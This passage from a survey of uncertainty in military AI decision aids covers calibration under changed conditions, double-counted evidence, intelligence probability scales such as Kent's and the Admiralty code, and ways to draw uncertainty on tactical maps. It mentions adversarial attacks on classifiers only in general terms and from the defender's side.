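Shaya also simulated a reference library with gaps. The network trained on images of all 40 types taken by a radar looking down at 15°, but of only 30 types at 60°. When tested on the other ten types at 60°, it identified 9.0% of the images correctly and mislabeled 89.5% as one of the 30. Accuracy on the missing types was higher, at 22.4%, when the network had trained on no images taken at 60°. The network seems to have learned that an image taken at 60° must show one of the types it had seen at that angle.

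Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the experiment recorded only the label the network chose, not its confidence. The proposed remedy does not need confidence scores. A radar's operators know the angle of each image, so software can compare that angle with the angle of the nearest reference image for each candidate type and send the case to an analyst if the gap is large.

### How well the usual remedies work

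*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence of 16 image models on satellite and aerial photographs, with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur added at five levels. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the heaviest, where cloud covered the whole image. A sound model would report low confidence on such an image, but almost every model became overconfident, and calibration errors at the heaviest level ranged from 0.32 to 0.82.

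Under cloud, models pretrained on overhead imagery were less well calibrated than models pretrained on everyday photographs. On clear images, both groups had calibration errors below 0.04. At the middle level of cloud, the error was 0.40 for the overhead models and 0.24 for the others. Lehmann and colleagues found that the overhead models' internal representations changed less when the image deteriorated, which may be why their confidence stayed high. This is only a correlation, and one overhead model, Panopticon, had a similarly rigid representation but was the least overconfident of all.

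They then tried three remedies:

- Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by one number, chosen on calibration images, to make all its probabilities more or less extreme. Fitted on clear images, it left the overhead models' error at the middle level of cloud at 0.40.
- Ensembles helped somewhat at that level, but for one model they made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud.
- A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method used here in place of the network's last layer, roughly halved the error under severe cloud. It also tripled the error on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

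A common safeguard is to send the least confident labels to a person. On clear images, setting aside the least confident 10% made the remaining labels more accurate. This benefit shrank to nothing as the images got worse, because the models gave many wrong labels as much confidence as right ones. Choosing a model that was well calibrated on clear images didn't help much either, because the 16 models' calibration rankings on clear images and under cloud were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order).

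Roschewitz and colleagues report more encouraging results. They trained 420 models for eight tasks on medical and everyday images and tested them on real changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a new location. Ensembles improved calibration throughout, especially when the developer calibrated each member before combining them. For single models, the most effective method was to add unrelated pictures of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images, when fitting the correction to the model's confidence. Adding these pictures often made ensembles worse, and methods that improved calibration under changed conditions often worsened it under the original ones.

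The two teams probably disagree about ensembles partly because they built them differently. Lehmann and colleagues used members that shared one fixed image model and differed only in a small final layer, so a corrupted image caused much the same errors in all of them. Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained models. The simulated cloud was also probably a more severe change than a new scanner.

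Another approach lowers confidence when an input lies far from the training data. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on object detection in driving scenes. On corrupted inputs, ordinary confidence corrections were little better than none, while versions that took this distance into account did consistently better. But when Roschewitz and colleagues tested a method of this kind, it helped on some tasks, hurt on others and made little difference on many.

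There is little direct evidence on military targets. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar target recognition, still lists uncertainty estimates and the handling of unfamiliar targets as future work. Developers should expect calibration to worsen in a new theatre and should measure it again there.

### Prediction sets after a change

Conformal prediction guarantees a hit rate only for cases like those used to set its threshold. Statisticians have adapted it to changed conditions in two main ways.

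Weighting gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Suppose 90 of 100 calibration images came from daylight cameras and 10 from night cameras, but half of tonight's images will come from night cameras. The developer gives each night image nine times the weight of a daylight one. The guarantee then holds for the new mixture if the weights are right and only the mixture has changed. However, the threshold now depends heavily on ten images, and the 100 carry about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. Weighting also cannot help with a camouflage pattern that appears in none of the calibration images.

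The alternative is to adjust the threshold during use. Suppose the aid is allowed to miss the truth 10% of the time. After each miss, it could lower the miss rate it aims for by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger, and after each success raise it by 0.1 points. Over a long enough run, the actual miss rate approaches 10%, however conditions change. But the guarantee covers only the average over the whole run, so misses can still cluster just after a change, when the staff may most need the sets to be right. As with the adaptive method of Noorani and colleagues, someone must also establish the correct answer after each case.

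*Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) points out that conformal methods in imaging are of limited use when new conditions are first encountered, because they need calibration data from those conditions.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Estimates can also go wrong when software combines them. Suppose a missile launcher is as likely to be at a site as not, and two services then each report an 80% probability that it is there. An 80% probability means odds of 4 to 1, so each report multiplies the even starting odds by 4. If the services' errors are unrelated, the two reports together raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both services read the same drone feed in the same way, the second report adds no information and the probability stays at 80%.

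In many real cases, reports are only partly independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard formula for measurements whose errors follow a bell curve, in which k reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ count as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the two launcher reports count as 1.33 independent reports, and the combined probability is about 86%.

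Base rates can be double-counted too. Suppose only 10% of vessels are hostile, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. Two services with unrelated evidence each conclude that a vessel is 50% likely to be hostile, so each must have found evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 9. Together, their evidence should raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. Software that multiplied the two reported odds would get 1 to 1, or 50%, because each report already includes the low base rate. To combine the reports correctly, the software needs the base rate that each service started from.

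The error grows when headquarters pass their conclusions back and forth. *State Estimation* (2026) describes this circular reasoning in networks of robots. If two headquarters each start at 80% and treat every message as new evidence, the first to receive a message rises to 94%. Its reply raises the other headquarters to 98.5%, and one more message raises the first receiver to 99.9%, although nobody has looked at the site again.

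If the software can identify exactly which evidence two estimates share, it can divide that evidence out. *Event-Triggered Distributed Target Tracking via PRIMEX* (2026) judges this impractical in sensor networks with limited bandwidth, since every node would have to identify what earlier exchanges had already contributed. When the overlap is unknown, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends cautious methods such as covariance intersection, which combines estimates without overconfidence whatever the correlation between their errors. For the launcher, the same approach would give 80% even if the services had worked independently, and in that case it would discard some real evidence.

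Telling an aid to count each source once can also make its estimates worse when the reports' errors are unrelated. Shao and colleagues gave language models sets of reports, each 65% reliable, with three reports from each source. Three agreeing reports are worth 3 independent ones if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and only 1 if they are copies. When the errors were unrelated, two leading models were almost exactly right without the instruction. With it, they counted each source once, and their answers were typically about 21 percentage points off.

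### Keeping track of where a report came from

A fusion system can't tell from the probabilities alone how much two reports overlap. Two identical outputs might come from two photographs or from two runs of the same software on one photograph. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule using only the probabilities can tell these cases apart. The system needs a record of each output's provenance, meaning the original observations it came from.

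Jin and colleagues' method groups outputs that share an origin. For each possible answer, it takes the smallest amount of evidence that any output in a group gives, then adds these amounts across groups. In a study of robots handing objects to people, they made up to eight copies of every output, and none of the system's 720 decisions for each model changed. The design guarantees this result for exact copies. In the main version, one missing output reduces its whole group's evidence to zero, which is a drawback on unreliable networks.

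A good score does not prove that a system counted its evidence correctly. In four of the same study's 12 tests with copied sources, treating the copies as separate evidence improved the Brier score. This can happen when a model is underconfident, because double counting raises its probabilities. The two errors then offset each other, but the system could become badly overconfident if the number of copies changed.

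Reports with separate origins don't always have independent errors either, since smoke can blind two cameras at once. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) therefore treats an ordinary camera and a thermal camera watching for drones as dependent sources. The system averages their two subjective opinions, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. If both cameras give belief 0.8 and uncertainty 0.2 that a drone is present, the combined opinion has those same values. If one camera gives those values and the other detects nothing, the system treats the second camera as having no information, and the result is belief 0.67 and uncertainty 0.33.

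Averaging works less well when the cameras give conflicting results. If one gives belief 0.8 to "drone" and the other gives 0.8 to "no drone", the average is 0.4 for each, and the uncertainty stays at 0.2. Suttorp and colleagues added a step that first converts conflict into uncertainty, which in its simplest form would raise the uncertainty to 0.71. An operator would surely want to see the higher figure. But the step made no measurable difference on their test videos, because a drone was nearly always in view and the cameras almost never gave confident but conflicting results. Using both cameras did raise the main accuracy score, from about 0.60 to 0.67.

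### When an enemy wants the figures to be wrong

Unlike clouds or shared feeds, an enemy may try to mislead military AI. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Pearson, Jolley and Evans, 2018), a paper on British defence, listed such deception as an open research question and noted that an enemy might use its own AI to carry it out.

Laboratory research has since shown that an attacker who alters an input can change a classifier's stated confidence as well as its label, and can sometimes change the confidence alone. This can harm a unit that sends low-confidence labels to analysts, because raising the confidence of wrong labels keeps analysts from seeing them, and lowering the confidence of correct labels overloads analysts with needless work. The experiments show that high confidence is no evidence that an input is genuine, but not how often an enemy could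 succeed, because most of them altered digital files from public image collections, which is easier than deceiving a sensor in the field.

Defenders can monitor more than the confidence score. Lehmann and colleagues point to detectors that compare a network's internal activity on a new image with its activity on training images. A sudden rise in the frequency of one label, or in the share of very confident labels, can be a reason to investigate. So can a contradiction between different kinds of sensor, and a step like the one Suttorp and colleagues added might help when an enemy is using deception. Staff can also insert cases with known answers to check whether the aid's accuracy has dropped.

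These checks detect anomalies, but a good deception, such as repainting vehicles in a familiar pattern, may not produce any. *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (2019) warns that even reports from friendly machines may contain other machines' mistakes or distortions planted by enemy malware. A provenance record would help staff find every conclusion that depended on a compromised sensor, but only after they had discovered the compromise.

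### Labelling what is wrong

Marusich and colleagues prefer defect labels to the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric". The labels come from "uncertainty of information", a scheme that researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory developed to label both a defect and its source. The scheme's full list has eight kinds of defect: corrupt, incomplete, inconsistent, questionable, imperfect, disjoint, imprecise and inaccurate. The source might be text, imagery, a network or a device.

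The list is not settled. *Data Sources and the Uncertainty of Information (UoI) Experimental Research* (Raglin, Emlet and colleagues, 2022), which also surveyed 26 soldiers, used an earlier version with seven categories, including "complicated" but not "imperfect" or "inaccurate". Its four kinds of source were devices, information, networks and visualisation, which was included because an unsuitable display can create doubt. The labels overlap, and "imperfect" could cover all the others, so two analysts might well label the same report differently.

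Raglin and colleagues combine the labels in a weighted sum of the defects in each source, with further terms for factors that matter to the decision. The weights let a commander treat a corrupt image as more serious for one task than for another. But the total doesn't show which defects produced it. Suppose a drone image is badly corrupt, at 0.6, with a weight of 0.5, and a patrol report is slightly incomplete, at 0.3, with a weight of 1. Each adds 0.30 to the total, although the first calls for a new image and the second for a radio call to the patrol. The total also isn't a probability, so nobody can test its calibration. Marusich and colleagues allow the system to show each contribution separately, which seems better.

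They also call for confidence measures with several dimensions in large systems built from many AI services. Suppose one service detects an object, another identifies it and a third predicts where it will go. If each is right 90% of the time when the services before it were right, all three are right only about 73% of the time. If each passes on just its answer, the last one will still display 90% confidence. Passing on a probability would correct that figure, but it would not show that the identification rested on a single corrupt image, or that two services had used the same feed.

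Marusich and colleagues do not say which dimensions to use. Good candidates would be those that call for different actions, such as how many separate original sources a report has, its known defects and how closely current conditions match those of the last calibration test. Each service that handles the report would have to pass this information on with it, including services that belong to other countries and were never designed to carry it.

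## Should uncertainty be stated in words or in numbers?

Commanders usually receive estimates of uncertainty in words. An analyst writes that an attack is "unlikely", or a watch officer reports by radio that a boat is "probably" armed. Since the 1950s, intelligence services have tried to ensure that writers and readers understand such words the same way, mostly by choosing a short list of terms and assigning each a range of probabilities. A decision aid's output has to fit into that system, so a probability of 0.63 may be converted into a word before anyone acts on it.

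### How the vocabularies began

In March 1951, a U.S. national intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department planner asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the planner, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

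Kent and a colleague drew up a table to prevent this. Their first version had 11 phrases, which made finer distinctions than the evidence could support, so they cut it to five. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. They reserved "possible", with no adjective, for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, so that readers could tell an unknown chance from a 50% chance.

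Some people laughed at Kent's table, some were indifferent, and some gave reasoned objections. Kent called his opponents "poets". They thought writing about human affairs could convey only a general sense, and one accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Specialists who defined their terms defined them differently. Interpreters of aerial photographs used "possible" roughly where Kent would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain". Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement about other terms.

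In 1976, the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency tried stating uncertainty in percentages. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became its director that year, wondered why his analysts couldn't use percentages as weather forecasters did. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the agency put percentages on the judgments in some of its reports, along with a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the sources. It then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few cared for the letters, so the agency dropped the letters and put percentages on every major judgment in one series of reports.

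The practice faded within a few years, after the officials who had pushed for it left. An analyst who wrote such reports also blamed poor training and a failure to track whether the judgments proved accurate. The survey is weak evidence for using percentages, because five in six readers did not answer it and it measured only what readers liked.

### The scales in use now

The current U.S. scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Each scale has seven steps.

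| UK term | UK range | U.S. term | U.S. range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
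| Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

NATO's scale has five terms: "unlikely" (10–40%), "even chance" (40–60%), "likely" (60–90%) and one more at each end. An estimate of 85% is "likely" in a NATO report, but "highly likely" in a British one and "very likely" in an American one.

The British yardstick has gaps between its ranges, so it has no term for some probabilities, such as exactly 50%. The gaps suit analysts who think in rough steps, but they don't suit software. The yardstick also includes "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban, though it now has a stated range.

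Analysts don't always follow official scales for expressing uncertainty. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, found that they used a wide variety of phrases, left out some of the standard ones and sometimes gave the rest a different meaning from the official one. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, propose measuring how people already understand the terms, then setting the probability ranges to match.

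### Likelihood, confidence and reliability

The scales above express likelihood, the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen. Intelligence reports also include a rating of analytic confidence in the basis for that probability. The UK government describes analytic confidence as the soundness and stability of the assessment's foundations, and rates it high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the situation is. An analyst can have high confidence in a likelihood of 50%, such as the likelihood that a fair coin will land heads.

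A third rating applies to a single incoming report. In the Admiralty code, a letter rates the source and a number rates the information, so a report might be marked B2.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
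| E | Unreliable | 5 | Probably false |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The code uses separate characters for the source and the report because a reliable source can pass on a false report and an unreliable one can be right. But the number scale mixes different ideas, since a 1 depends on corroboration while 2 to 5 are degrees of probability with no stated ranges. Kent complained that "possibly true" sat in the middle of the scale as though it meant even odds. F and 6 mean there are no grounds for a rating, so software that converted the characters to scores from one to six and averaged them would treat an unknown source as worse than one with a record of being wrong. Staff might also treat a report as corroborated and give it a 1 when two services had copied it from the same drone feed.

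An analyst might write, "We have high confidence, from a reliable source, that the enemy is likely to cross the river tonight." "Likely" expresses the probability of a crossing, 55–80% on the U.S. scale. "High confidence" describes how well supported that estimate is, and "reliable" describes the source's record. A hurried reader could easily merge the three and think the crossing is almost certain, when the analyst may have meant that there was very good evidence for a probability of 65%.

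To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Its directive lists factors that confidence may depend on, such as the quantity and quality of the sources, but does not define "high", "moderate" or "low". Analysts can also make the mistake of stating their confidence without a likelihood. Wheaton's *Looking at the Fine Print* criticizes a sentence in a U.S. estimate on Iran that expresses high confidence in a judgment without giving its probability. Readers then have to guess the probability, and many will probably guess close to 100%.

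### How readers interpret the terms

An online experiment tested the NATO scale on 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada. Participants first saw the scale, then read an invented intelligence forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Some saw only the word "likely" or "unlikely", some saw the word with its percentage range, and some saw only the range, such as "60% - 90%". The forecast stayed on the screen while they gave their best estimate of the probability that the analyst had in mind.

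Among people who had seen the full scale, the results were as follows.

| Forecast | Best estimate inside the official range | Answered exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 23% |
| Word and range | 69% | 6% |
| Range only | 69% | 3% |

When people saw only words, their median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or close to 50%. Some may have used 50% to mean "don't know", but even with everyone who answered about 50% left out, the ranges produced better agreement with the scale. About half of the people took the option to look at the scale again before answering. This helped those who had only a word, but they still agreed with the scale less than people who had the range in the sentence.

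Printing the range only partly solves the problem. Nearly a third of the people who saw "60% - 90%" or "10% - 40%" gave a best estimate outside that range. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the answer, so trained staff might do better. The experiment also measured only whether people understood the forecast, and someone can understand a probability and still make a poor decision with it.

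In earlier experiments with sentences from international climate reports, readers came closer to the intended meaning of a probability term when its numerical range appeared beside it than when they had a separate table to consult. This held across 24 countries and 17 languages, and another team got a similar result with the U.S. intelligence scale. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed that team's data because its measure had penalised some readers unfairly. If the official range for "even chance" was 40–60% and a reader took it to mean 45–55%, the original measure counted only 50% agreement, although the reader's whole range lay inside the official one. A fairer measure raised agreement for every format but did not remove the differences between formats. Mandel, who led a NATO research group on uncertainty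 in intelligence (SAS-114), and Irwin concluded that intelligence services' current methods do not get writers and readers to attach the same meaning to a term.

It is less clear whether the word adds anything to the range. In the NATO-scale experiment, including the word made almost no difference. In a study of the risks of a cancer treatment, people overestimated the risk when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it far more when the word "common" was added. An operator who reads "likely (60–90%)" may similarly give the word more weight than the range.

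### What numbers do to forecasts and decisions

Even if every reader had memorized the scale, words would convey less information than numbers. If a calibrated aid marks 50 vehicles as 62% likely to be hostile and another 50 as 88%, the NATO term for both groups is "likely". Staff who see only that word can't tell which vehicles to check first.

Jeffrey Friedman, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues tested how rounding affects accuracy, using 888,328 forecasts of world events from a forecasting tournament. When they rounded each number to the kind of range that a word covers, including the ranges recommended for intelligence analysts, the forecasts consistently became less accurate. The forecasters' finer distinctions had therefore carried information. But these forecasters had used numbers from the start, so the result does not show whether an analyst who normally writes "likely" would become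 more accurate by switching to numbers.

In survey experiments by Friedman, Zeckhauser and Jennifer Lerner, national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This contradicts critics' worry that precise figures make decision-makers bolder. The critics were partly right about the people making the estimates, because using numbers increased participants' overconfidence when they had to judge probabilities themselves, especially among those whose judgments were poorest.

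That second finding matters less for a decision aid than for an analyst who adjusts the aid's figure by hand, because the aid's estimates are numbers from the start and its developers can measure and correct its overconfidence. Feedback on past estimates might help such analysts, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's trial apparently didn't include any.

### The case for words

The UK government says it uses words because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, so "55%" would look more exact than it is. Analysts in the 1976 trial had the same worry. But a number can be given as a range or rounded to "about 60%", which is less exact than "63%" and still clearer than "likely". The official terms already stand for numerical ranges.

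Machine estimates can also be falsely precise. The fishing-boat estimate, for example, was 0.63 with one prior weight and 0.40 with another. Replacing the number with a word would not solve this problem, because the estimate would still move from NATO's "likely" to the border between "even chance" and "unlikely". The officer needs to know that the estimate is sensitive to the prior weight, and that information belongs in a separate statement about the evidence.

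Words are also quick and natural to use. People tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them in numbers. Even weather forecasters, whom Wilson treats as a model of precision, often avoid numbers. In one sample of tweets from the U.S. National Weather Service, 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts were in words. Words are especially useful to a patrol that is reporting under fire and has no figure to give. If asked for a percentage, the patrol might just invent one.

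Over the radio, "likely" is shorter than "six zero percent" and may be easier for an operator to take in while doing something else. But "likely" and "unlikely" differ by one syllable, and losing it to static would reverse the message. Some numbers also sound alike, such as "fifteen" and "fifty", which is why radio procedure has people say the digits one at a time. The experiments described above used written text, so they don't show which format is understood more reliably over a bad radio link.

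Words can also imply unintended advice. Kent noticed that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, yet calling it "improbable" sounds like a reason to ignore it. A watch officer who hears that a vessel is "unlikely to be hostile" may stop watching it, but might keep the crew at their stations if the same probability is given as "a 30% chance that it is hostile".

### Entering a machine's 0.63

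A probability of 0.63 is "likely" on all three scales. If one more boat search finds no weapons, the estimate falls to 0.55, which is "even chance" on NATO's scale but still "likely" on the British one. The U.S. scale includes 55% in both "roughly even chance" and "likely", so a programmer has to choose between them. Human analysts can work with such boundaries, but software needs an exact rule. If a live estimate hovers around a boundary, the word on the screen could change every few seconds although almost nothing has happened.

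*Communicating Uncertainties in CTI Reporting*, FIRST's guidance for teams that report on cyber threats, recommends the NATO terms and adds a note about range boundaries for software that reads or writes reports. It also warns that the percentages express how the terms relate to each other, "not quantitative probability". Programming software to turn "likely" back into a number would go against that warning.

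Converting words back into numbers can cause serious errors when systems combine reports. Suppose two aids with unrelated evidence each start from even odds and estimate a probability of 0.63. Together, their evidence supports 0.74. If each sends only the word "likely", and the receiving system replaces it with 0.75, the middle of NATO's range for that word, the combined figure is 0.90. The extra confidence comes entirely from the rounding. A language model that summarises the reports could change the estimate again by adding hedges.

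The word "confidence" also means different things in machine learning and intelligence analysis. A machine-learning model's "confidence score" of 0.63 is usually the probability it assigns to its chosen label, which intelligence analysts would call a likelihood. If an interface displayed "high confidence" for a label with a score of 0.95, it would suggest to an analyst that the evidence had been checked and found sound, even though the model might never have been trained on such an object.

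The uncertainty share in a subjective opinion is closer to analytic confidence, but it reflects only the amount of evidence. If smugglers had since moved to another harbour, five hundred boat searches from last year would still give a share near zero, but an analyst who considered how quickly the situation can change might well have low confidence in the estimate. Developers should therefore not convert the share automatically into "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence.

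It is safest for the aid to keep the original probability in the message and use the word as a label for it. "Likely (63%). Based on five searches, the latest on Tuesday" is short enough to read out over a radio. It includes both a term that fits the official scale for the officer and the number that the next system needs. It does not state analytic confidence, which a person can add.

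## How can uncertainty be drawn on a map or tactical display?

A label such as "Likely (63%)" is short enough to send about one boat, but an officer watching a coast may have a hundred contacts on the screen. Much of this work happens on a common operating picture, a map display of forces and events that several headquarters or units share. Sentences describing each symbol's uncertainty would soon cover the map, so designers have tried to show uncertainty graphically.

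### What standard symbols already show

Military maps have long had ways to show uncertainty. The U.S. symbol standard, MIL-STD-2525, and its NATO counterpart, APP-6, show a unit's identity by the frame around its symbol. A friendly unit has a blue rectangle, a hostile one a red diamond, and an unidentified one a yellow frame with four lobes. A dashed frame marks an "assumed friend" or a "suspect", which is a contact whose behaviour or origin suggests it may be hostile. Text beside the symbol can give the time of the report and an Admiralty rating such as B2.

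A dashed frame can mean that a unit's identity is uncertain or, if its identity is known, that its location is only planned or suspected. Staff who doubt both the identity and the location have the same dashed line for both. The frame also doesn't show how likely an identity is, so a contact with a 55% chance of being hostile and one with a 90% chance may both appear as suspects.

Tracking software usually estimates the error in a contact's position, and many displays can draw that error as an ellipse. If a sensor measures direction with a standard deviation of 1°, the position of a contact 20 km away is uncertain by about 350 m across the line of sight. If its range is uncertain by several kilometres, the ellipse is long and thin and points at the sensor.

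The operator also needs to know the probability that the true position is inside the ellipse. If the errors follow a two-dimensional bell curve, an ellipse drawn at k standard deviations contains the true position with probability 1 − e^(−k²/2), which is 39% for one standard deviation and 86% for two. An operator who remembers 68% and 95%, which apply to errors along a single line, will overestimate the probability for both ellipses.

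A track's age is harder to draw. A ship that can make 20 knots may be anywhere within 10 nautical miles of its last known position after half an hour, and within 20 after an hour, which is four times the area. If the display shows only a time label, the operator has to work this out. Winters, Hildebrand and colleagues write in *Building Situation Awareness* that operators in a U.S. Navy combat information centre often select or browse tracks one after another. They may therefore not read the time on an old track until they have a reason to select it.

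None of these conventions shows how probable an AI's label is, what else the object might be, or how much evidence there is. An empty patch of map may mean either that a patrol searched the area and found nothing or that nobody has looked. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian Defence Force, describes other gaps that software can create when it merges nearby symbols to reduce clutter, shows only the first page of search results, or leaves out data that would raise the display's security classification. Incoming messages sometimes have latitude and longitude swapped, and a small error ellipse around the wrong position would make it look trustworthy.

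### Changing a symbol or adding to it

Chung and Wark sort techniques for drawing uncertainty into two groups. Intrinsic techniques change the look of something already on the map, for example by fading or blurring it. Extrinsic techniques add an object, such as an error bar or a glyph (a small symbol whose parts each stand for a different quantity). The table lists the main techniques in each group, the kind of uncertainty each suits, and how each is most likely to fail on a military map.

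| Technique | Family | What it can express | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Intrinsic | One amount, such as doubt about identity or the age of a report | The contacts that most need a check become the hardest to see |
| Blur | Intrinsic | A vague position or boundary, or general doubt | It destroys detail and can look like a fault in the screen |
| Hue | Intrinsic | A few levels of doubt | It clashes with the colours for friend and enemy |
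| Saturation or lightness | Intrinsic | One amount, over an area or a symbol | Pale shades are hard to tell apart |
| Degraded or blended icon | Intrinsic | A probability between two identities | 50% looks the same whether the evidence is mixed or missing |
| Glyph | Extrinsic | Several quantities at once, such as speed, direction and the error in each | It takes up space, and users have to learn it |
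| Error bar or ellipse | Extrinsic | A range of values or positions | Users may think that nothing lies outside it, or take an ellipse for a weapon's range |
| Broken contour | Extrinsic | Doubt about where a boundary runs | A gap can look like a real opening |

An arrow showing an ocean current is one example of a glyph. Its direction and length show the current's direction and strength, and its head gets wider as the direction becomes less certain. This works when the arrows are the only thing on the chart, but a tactical map already uses arrows for movement and attack.

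Readers of hurricane maps often think the widening cone around a forecast track means that the storm itself will grow. An operator could similarly misread a growing uncertainty ellipse around a lost contact as a sign that the force has become larger.

Techniques also differ in how easily people understand them. MacEachren, Roth and colleagues studied how intuitive various visual signs of uncertainty are (*Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization*, 2012). According to a summary by Gardony, Whitig and Okano (*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, 2024), fuzziness and location ranked highest and transparency lowest, with colour value, arrangement and size in between. In their own headset display, Gardony and colleagues left the box around a target unchanged and put a bar or a row of dots above it, because fading or blurring the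 box could have made it harder to see.

Colour saturation can show uncertainty on a map, with pure colours for certain information and greyer ones for doubtful information. One early writer on the subject thought it the most logical choice, but several later experiments found that it worked poorly. In one of them, users still preferred it, which counts against Cassenti and Kaplan's proposal to choose a format by user preference.

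Preferences also vary with the job. When developers tested a program for forecasting the world's water balance, government decision-makers preferred colour and scientists preferred glyphs. The developers guessed that colour gives a better overview and glyphs are better for close analysis. A commander and an analyst sharing a map may therefore want uncertainty shown differently.

Showing uncertainty on a map does not always improve decisions. In an experiment that Chung and Wark review, people used a map of wetlands to make an easy decision, where to put a conservation area, and a hard one, where to put an airport. Showing uncertainty through texture or lightness brought their choices closer to those of experts for the conservation area but not for the airport. It had little effect on response times or confidence, so it probably did not clutter the map.

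Some of the benefit of a drawing comes from making a forecast explicit. In another experiment, marines saw a battlefield map that showed the enemy's expected movements as arrows, as blobs around the expected locations, or not at all. Both drawings helped them recall the direction and distance of the enemy's future position. But the marines without a drawing had to infer the enemy's intent from other information, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of drawing the uncertainty from the benefit of having the forecast on the map.

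All the intrinsic techniques have trouble showing more than one kind of uncertainty at once. Chung and Wark list 11 kinds, including precision, completeness, credibility and currency (how recent the information is), and found little research on how to show several together. They suggest combining opacity to show that a report is old, blur to show that its location is vague, and a degraded icon to show that it is ambiguous. But an operator who sees a pale, blurred, speckled icon might notice only that something is wrong with it, whereas Marusich and colleagues' defect labels identify the specific problem, such as whether the report is old or incomplete.

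The way data is drawn can also create uncertainty. Chung and Wark reproduce two images of the same artery from a medical scan. The artery appears blocked and in need of surgery in one image and healthy in the other, only because the display settings differ. A threshold for hiding faint radar contacts could have a similar effect on a tactical map.

### Movement, sound and detail on demand

Animation can show alternatives in turn. One method for soil maps switches each square between the colours of the soils it might contain, showing the more likely soils for longer. For a vehicle with a 70% chance of being a tank and a 30% chance of being a truck, the icon could be a tank for seven seconds in every ten and a truck for the other three. Unlike a faded tank icon, this shows what the alternative is. But someone who glances at the map sees only one possibility and no sign that it is uncertain.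 Blinking symbols also often mean "alert" on military displays.

Still images have usually done better than animation. In a test of an urban planning tool, people felt more confident about their estimates of uncertainty when the result and its uncertainty appeared side by side than when the screen switched between images four times a second. But animation may suit questions about time. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, cite an earlier experiment in which people judged when a ship would arrive at a pier. Under the most difficult conditions, a display that showed greater uncertainty with larger and faster motion improved their performance, while spatial and numerical displays did not.

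Sound and touch can convey uncertainty without cluttering the map. A program can raise the pitch of a tone as the pointer moves over a less certain area, and one research system used a force-feedback glove that made uncertain objects feel stiffer. Both methods work at only one point at a time, so the operator has to search for doubtful places instead of seeing them all at once. In a command post, a tone would also compete with the radio.

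In one study, people rated computer-generated faces for trustworthiness, and the researchers suggested using less trustworthy faces to deliver less reliable information. In a follow-up, people trusted plain text more than even a "trustworthy" face. A face could perhaps lower an operator's confidence in a report, but the operator would not know the reason for the doubt or be able to check it.

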